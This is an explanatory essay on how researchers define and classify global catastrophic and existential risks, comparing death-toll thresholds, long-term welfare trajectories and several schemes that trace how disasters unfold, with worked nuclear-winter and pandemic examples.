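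The line between extinction and survival is uncertain too. Baum cites estimates ranging from 150 to 40,000 people for the smallest isolated population likely to last for many generations. Willis and colleagues note that some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain.

Baum and Barrett use the three outcomes to answer a 1984 argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone, and argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Baum and Barrett reply that Parfit assumes the surviving 1% would quickly recover, with no lasting loss. If they never recovered, killing 99% could be comparable to extinction. Baum adds that the assumption of recovery lacks empirical support.

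The reply weakens Parfit's argument but does not overturn it. Suppose that failing to recover would be almost as bad as extinction, and that the loss would be very small by comparison if humanity did recover. The expected loss from the war that kills 99% is then roughly the loss from extinction multiplied by the chance of not recovering. Parfit's ranking holds as long as that chance is below one half. If it were 10%, this war would be about a tenth as bad as extinction, and the deaths of the last 1% would account for the other nine-tenths. The dispute is therefore about how likely recovery is, and a lack of evidence for recovery is no reason to think it unlikely.

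Baum and Barrett criticise Bostrom on similar grounds. In 2013 Bostrom played down the 1918 influenza and the two world wars because they are hard to see on a graph of world population since 1900. They object that the graph shows only what happened, while measuring a war's long-term harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the war. A small gap between the two would be invisible on the graph but could still add up to a vast loss if it never closed. Baum seems to have become more cautious about this over time. GiveWell's *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013) summarises him as describing the Second World War as an event with no significant long-term effect from an "astronomical" perspective.

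Baum and Barrett are right about the logic, but a war might also lead to institutions or inventions that leave later generations better off, and the graph doesn't rule that out either.

Baum and Barrett suggest that the most precise term would be "permanent catastrophe", meaning any event that permanently reduces total welfare at each moment from then on. A permanent catastrophe has no minimum size, so a single death could qualify. They ask the reader to choose between saving one life for certain and a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction. If only the 8.3 billion people alive today count, the second option saves 0.83 lives on average, slightly fewer than the first. If future generations count too, the second option seems far better. But the person saved might also affect the whole future, and Baum and Barrett consider the choice an open question.

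They propose a better term but do not campaign for it. They object to both of the usual terms because "existential" suggests a loss of existence and "global" refers to space, not time. An attack that killed one tourist from each continent would also be global in a sense. But they think that arguments over terminology can waste a research field's time, and that any of the common terms will do if the analysis of the risks is correct.

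### An illustration

These invented figures show how the trajectory view works. Suppose welfare would otherwise be 100 units a year for a billion years, a total of 100 billion units. In the first case, a disaster removes 99% of welfare, which then recovers evenly over 10,000 years. The loss is the area of a triangle, ½ × 99 × 10,000 = 495,000 units. In the second, welfare is permanently 0.1% lower, for a loss of 0.1 × 1 billion = 100 million units. The third case is extinction. The last column shows the loss if each year's welfare counts for 1% less than the year before.

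| Event | Units lost | Share of the total | Units lost, discounted by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% loss, recovering over 10,000 years | 495,000 | 0.0005% | About 9,800 |
| Permanent 0.1% loss | 100 million | 0.1% | 10 |
| Extinction | 100 billion | 100% | 10,000 |

Without discounting, the permanent loss is about 200 times as bad as the near-total one. Yet if the permanent loss began with the deaths of 0.1% of humanity, about 8.3 million people today, it would fall short of the threshold of 10 million deaths. The near-total loss could kill more than 8 billion people and would pass every death-toll threshold in use.

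### Forecasts and future people

The order of the first two events depends entirely on how much future welfare counts. Baum and Barrett assume that a unit of welfare is worth the same whenever it occurs. With a discount of only 1% a year, the 99% loss becomes nearly as bad as extinction and about 980 times as bad as the permanent 0.1% loss. Their assumption has respectable arguments behind it but is controversial, as is the further idea that it is a loss if future people never exist. Shulman and Thornley note that many people deny that this would be an overwhelming moral loss. They argue that democratic governments should therefore base their policy on the interests of people alive now, and for that purpose a death toll is quite a good measure.

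Even someone who values all welfare equally needs forecasts that nobody can check. In the illustration, the 0.1% loss matches the 99% loss only if it lasts for about 5 million years. The 1918 influenza was little more than a century ago, and it is already hard to say whether it left people today better or worse off than they would have been.

The sums also become unmanageable if the future might be infinitely valuable, a possibility that Baum and Barrett do not rule out. Any non-zero chance of infinite value makes the expected value infinite, and it is then unclear how to compare one option with another. To get round this, they compare actions by cost-effectiveness:

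cost-effectiveness = (reduction in the probability of global catastrophe × severity) ÷ cost

If every catastrophe is equally severe, severity cancels out when one compares two actions. But the formula then treats a catastrophe with a full recovery as no different from extinction, as Baum and Barrett acknowledge. Someone must also set some kind of threshold for which events count as global catastrophes, because without one there is no probability to put into the formula.

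A numerical threshold for a global catastrophe is easy to state and, eventually, to check. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a 10% fall in population by 2100 at 33%, and census data will show whether it happened. Deaths can be hard to count, and estimates for Covid-19 fall on both sides of 10 million, but better records can narrow that disagreement. By contrast, no records available this century could show whether a loss will last for a billion years.

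## What is gained by classifying risks by how they unfold?

Some researchers classify risks by the steps that lead to harm, rather than by the harm itself, as measured by death tolls or long-term trajectories. This is useful mainly because disasters with quite different causes can pass through the same step, so a measure that blocks that step helps against all of them.

In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Avin, Wintle and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Earlier research had mostly traced single scenarios, each usually within one academic discipline. The scheme was meant to show what these scenarios have in common and what nobody had studied.

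### Critical systems, spread and failures of prevention

The scheme describes a risk by the critical systems it damages, how the damage spreads around the world, and the human failures that let both happen.

A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce "humanity's ability to survive in its current form". Avin and colleagues sort these systems into seven groups, from lower to higher: physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole-organism, ecological and sociotechnological. Higher systems depend on lower ones, as a body needs working organs and organs need working cells. The sociotechnological group includes food supply and health care, which keep the population at its present size. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the groups overlap. The acidity of the oceans, for instance, is hard to separate from the carbon cycle.

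A failed harvest in one region falls far short of a global catastrophe, so the scheme also needs global spread mechanisms, the ways a failure can come to threaten most of the world's people. It divides these into three groups.

- Natural processes on a global scale: some events are large enough to affect the whole planet directly, and air and water can carry dust or toxins around it.
- Human networks: people, goods, data and ideas travel through transport and communication systems.
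- Replicators: some threats copy themselves. They can be biological, like bacteria, digital, like computer worms, or cultural, like ideologies.

Mechanisms often combine. A virus that infects fish would spread much faster if ocean currents carried it, and a mosquito can board an aeroplane.

Failures of prevention and mitigation occur at several levels. Individuals misjudge risks or think only of the short term. Institutions may have bad incentives. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, for example, Japan's nuclear regulators had to both promote the industry and supervise it. At the supra-institutional level, governments may fail to cooperate because they disagree about who should bear the cost. Avin and colleagues also include an interpersonal level, between individuals and institutions.

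### An asteroid and a laboratory leak

Suppose a large asteroid hits the Earth. Nobody had the technology to deflect it, which is a failure of prevention. The impact throws up dust, which spreads around the world through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight for so long that the food system, a critical system, cannot cope. Classifying this risk by origin would only tell us that it is natural, whereas classifying it by how it unfolds shows two ways people could have changed the outcome: deflecting the asteroid or finding another source of food.

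In a pandemic that starts with a laboratory leak, the pathogen attacks the body's organs, so the critical systems affected include anatomical ones. It spreads as a biological replicator, helped by travel networks and perhaps by air and water. The failures to prevent the leak could begin with a careless or poorly trained worker. The laboratory might also be understaffed or reward speed over safety, and outside bodies might neither monitor it nor enforce the rules.

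A pandemic that began because governments spent too little on monitoring animals for disease could damage the same systems and spread in the same way as one that began with a laboratory leak. Only the failures of prevention would differ, but that difference matters greatly for stopping the next pandemic, since better laboratory inspections would do nothing about a virus on a farm.

### What the tables show

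Avin and colleagues applied the scheme to eight scenarios: asteroid impact, volcanic super-eruption, natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, a bioengineered pathogen, weaponised artificial intelligence and geoengineering termination shock. Termination shock is the rapid warming that could follow if people cooled the planet artificially and then suddenly stopped. In their table of critical systems against spread mechanisms, the colour of each cell shows how many scenarios could damage that system through that mechanism.

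The main result is a stronger case for foods that can be produced without sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on dead wood. Bostrom and Ćirković had noticed that impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear wars could all cause mass starvation by blocking sunlight, so these foods would help after any of them. Anyone who looked only at nuclear war might reasonably put all their effort into disarmament instead.

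A companion table does the same for six ways of reducing risk: asteroid deflection, more resilient digital systems, food production without photosynthesis, limits on human contact during a pandemic, nuclear disarmament, and restrictions on the spread of risky technologies. Avin and colleagues suggest that a government facing an unfamiliar threat could also use the scheme to find out which experts to call, and that researchers could examine neglected combinations of systems and mechanisms to look for dangers nobody has thought of. But an empty cell may mean that there is no danger or only that none of the eight scenarios fell there.

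### Limits of the scheme

The tables leave out prevention failures. Avin and colleagues explain that including them would split each scenario into many finer ones, as with the laboratory leak and the farm virus, and they leave that work for later. This is a loss because human failures are often the part of a disaster that policy can most easily change.

The cells also contain no probabilities, so a measure that covers more cells or more hazards is not necessarily better value for money. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a famine caused by blocked sunlight over the next century is 5% from nuclear war, 0.1% from a super-eruption and 0.001% from an asteroid. An alternative foods programme that would prevent 40% of these famines lowers the total chance by 0.4 × 5.101, or about 2 percentage points. Disarmament that halves the chance of nuclear war lowers the total chance of famine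 by 2.5 points. At equal cost, disarmament is the better choice even though it addresses only one hazard, and it would also prevent deaths from the bombs themselves.

Different probabilities can put the food programme ahead of disarmament. Sundaram and Mani cite an argument by Cassidy and Mani that the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century may be as high as one in six. If every such eruption would otherwise cause a famine, the food programme would lower the total chance by about 8.7 percentage points, far more than disarmament would. Ord's much lower figure for volcanoes, one in 10,000, covers only existential catastrophes. Avin and colleagues accept that priorities also depend on probability, effectiveness and cost. They present overlap as a reason to analyse several risks together, and that more modest claim seems right.

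The counts also depend on how the table divides its categories. If it split the food system into crops, livestock and fisheries, the same famine could fill three cells instead of one. In their chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp argue that any categorisation of risks will be at least partly arbitrary. This objection doesn't affect the result about sunlight, which depends on a shared physical cause rather than the number of cells.

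The scheme does not separate recoverable disasters from permanent ones, which is its most important limit for deciding what makes a catastrophe existential. Two wars that destroyed the same food system by the same route would be classified the same way, even if civilisation recovered from only one of them. A bloodless but permanent world tyranny hardly fits the scheme at all, because it need not threaten anyone's survival.

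Avin and colleagues also suggest looking for critical systems in the history of past collapses, but their example, Easter Island, is now in doubt. Islanders supposedly cut down palms to make canoes until the ecology, the food supply and finally the society failed. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues tested this account in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024), a study of 15 islanders whose remains date from about 1670 to 1950. A population crash reduces genetic variety among the survivors' descendants, and the genomes are inconsistent with a severe crash in the 1600s. The island did lose its palms, so the evidence counts against the social collapse, not the deforestation. The scheme does not depend on this example, but the example shows that a plausible chain of failing systems may describe a collapse that never happened.

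### Three other schemes and one nuclear winter

Later schemes classify different aspects of the same sequence of events. For example, a faulty early-warning system might report a nuclear attack, leading the government that receives the report to launch its own missiles. Cities would burn, and the smoke would block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. In Avin and colleagues' scheme, the critical system is food, the smoke spreads through the air, and the failures of prevention include the faulty warning system and the decision to trust it.

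**Hazard, vulnerability and exposure.** Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper first published in 2018, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to hazards, the outside sources of danger. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is the point where the hazard meets that weakness. In the nuclear case, the war and its smoke are the hazard, dependence on ordinary crops is a vulnerability, and the smoke's spread over much of the world's farmland is the exposure. The formula is meant to show that reducing any one of the three factors reduces the whole risk. It has no units, and nobody could use it to calculate a risk.

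Liu and colleagues then sort vulnerabilities by why they exist. The table applies their four types to the nuclear winter.

| Type of vulnerability | Why it exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | It is part of being human | People need a steady supply of food |
| Passive | Nobody acted | Governments have not invested in foods for a sunless winter |
| Active | People acted without enough care | The world relies on a few staple crops |
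| Intentional | Someone keeps it on purpose | Missiles stand ready to launch on warning of an attack |

For the last row, Liu and colleagues quote the theorist Kenneth Boulding, who observed that nuclear weapons with no chance of going off would not deter anybody. If that is right, better engineering alone cannot remove the danger of an accidental war, because governments accept some risk to maintain deterrence. The line between passive and active vulnerabilities is less clear, as Liu and colleagues admit for institutions.

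Looking for vulnerabilities has already cast doubt on the common assumption that a volcanic eruption would have to be a super-eruption to cause a global catastrophe. Sundaram and Mani describe a 2021 study in which Mani and colleagues looked for places near volcanoes where systems such as shipping lanes and submarine cables converge. The study suggested that smaller eruptions in these places could have global effects.

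Classifying risks by how they unfold helps identify the stages at which people can intervene. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) classifies extinction risks by how they get past three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction. Each risk belongs to one class for each layer.

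- Origin: a natural risk involves nobody. If a few people cause the harm, the risk is unseen when they do not foresee it, an accident when they foresee but do not intend it, and malicious when they intend it. The matching classes for large numbers of people are latent, commons and conflict risks.
- Scaling: a large risk does enormous damage before anyone can respond. A leverage risk grows hugely in a few steps, and a cascading risk grows through many moderate ones.
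- Endgame: a catastrophe can kill everyone directly because it is everywhere (ubiquity), because people carry it with them (vector), or because someone hunts down the survivors (agency). It can also cause extinction indirectly by ruining the environment (habitat) or by removing an ability that humanity needs (capability).

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use two nuclear war scenarios to show why all three stages matter. In one, a false alarm leads to a nuclear winter that kills everyone. In the other, a conventional proxy war escalates into nuclear war, civilisation collapses permanently, and a later disaster kills the survivors.

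| Stage | False alarm | Proxy war |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Accident | Conflict |
| Scaling | Leverage | Leverage |
| Endgame | Habitat | Capability |

More reliable warning systems would help prevent a nuclear war started by a false alarm, but would do little to prevent one that grew out of a dispute between states, which calls for diplomacy. After a war, stored food might save people from a nuclear winter, but survivors of a collapse of civilization would also need the knowledge and tools to rebuild.

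Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two reasons for departing from Avin and colleagues' scheme. They are concerned only with extinction, so they must ask what would stop a global catastrophe from killing everyone. They also want to know why a defence fails, whichever system the disaster damages, so they leave out the earlier scheme's list of 45 critical systems. They point out that natural and engineered pandemics might call for different policies even if they damaged the same systems and spread in the same way. Avin and colleagues could answer that their prevention failures capture this difference, though their tables do not. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard the two classifications as complementary.

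Their scheme also leads to some simple mathematics. Let c be the probability that a risk causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. The probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

Suppose c is 10%, g is 50% and e is 1%, so that p is 0.05%. Lowering e from 1% to 0.5% halves p to 0.025%. Lowering c by the same half percentage point, from 10% to 9.5%, reduces p only to 0.0475%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that one should ask which probability is easiest to halve. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100% and hard to change, so money should go to deflecting the asteroid and securing food supplies. For many other risks, returns diminish within each layer, so a large enough budget should cover all three.

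This approach separates extinction from survival, which Avin and colleagues' tables cannot do, but it leaves out existential catastrophes that people survive, such as a permanent tyranny.

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that most people now depend on a single worldwide system of trade, politics and technology. It avoids the term "existential risk" because applying the term requires judging which outcomes are as bad as extinction. Its framework consists of hazards, vulnerabilities, amplification and latent risk.

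In the nuclear case, the hazard comes from inside the global system, since states built the weapons. Vulnerability is a property of the system, such as small grain stocks and dependence on imports. Amplification is the process that makes the damage grow. After a failed harvest, for example, governments might ban food exports to protect their own citizens, which would raise prices further and leave people in importing countries to starve. A latent risk already exists but becomes active only under certain conditions, particularly after another catastrophe. If people were cooling the planet artificially when the war began, the war might halt the programme, and rapid warming could follow once the smoke cleared.

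Vulnerability and amplification are hard to separate, because a system that amplifies shocks is more vulnerable to them. The distinction is still useful for deciding when to act. For example, countries have to build up grain stocks before a war, but they can still agree not to ban exports after one. The benefit of including latent risk is clearer, because a list that treats each hazard separately would miss a danger that appears only in the aftermath of another.

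### The UN report on escalating hazards

In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, written for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) apply similar thinking to an existing list of hazards. They argue that definitions and classifications often concentrate on the final outcome, and that more attention should go to how hazards escalate. Like Liu and colleagues, they analyse risk in terms of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Avin was one of the experts who commented on their work.

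Stauffer and colleagues started with 302 hazards that the UN office and the International Science Council had catalogued. They selected ten that they judged could grow into global or existential catastrophes, based on a literature review, expert consultation and 254 survey responses.

- Geological: volcanic gases and aerosols.
- Biological: deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms.
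- Technological: nuclear agents and nuclear winter, radiation agents, infrastructure disruption, and hazards related to the internet of things.
- Social: international armed conflict and environmental degradation from conflict.

They added climate change and artificial intelligence as processes that could create or worsen other hazards. They also looked for features that the dangerous hazards share, such as spreading by themselves, overwhelming normal emergency services and eroding trust between those who must cooperate. Governments could use these features to prepare for hazards that nobody has listed yet. The report also recommends looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that would slow or stop a disaster as it grows. This is similar to Avin and colleagues' idea of finding one measure that works against several threats.

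The ten entries are less tidy than the reasoning behind them because they mix causes with later stages. The imaginary nuclear war would fall under at least three: armed conflict, radiation, and nuclear winter. The list also reflects what experts thought could escalate, without estimating how likely that is. Asteroid impacts are missing, although the report mentions that they might directly cause human extinction. Avin and colleagues' scheme would group them with volcanic aerosols, because both can block the sun and stop crops from growing.
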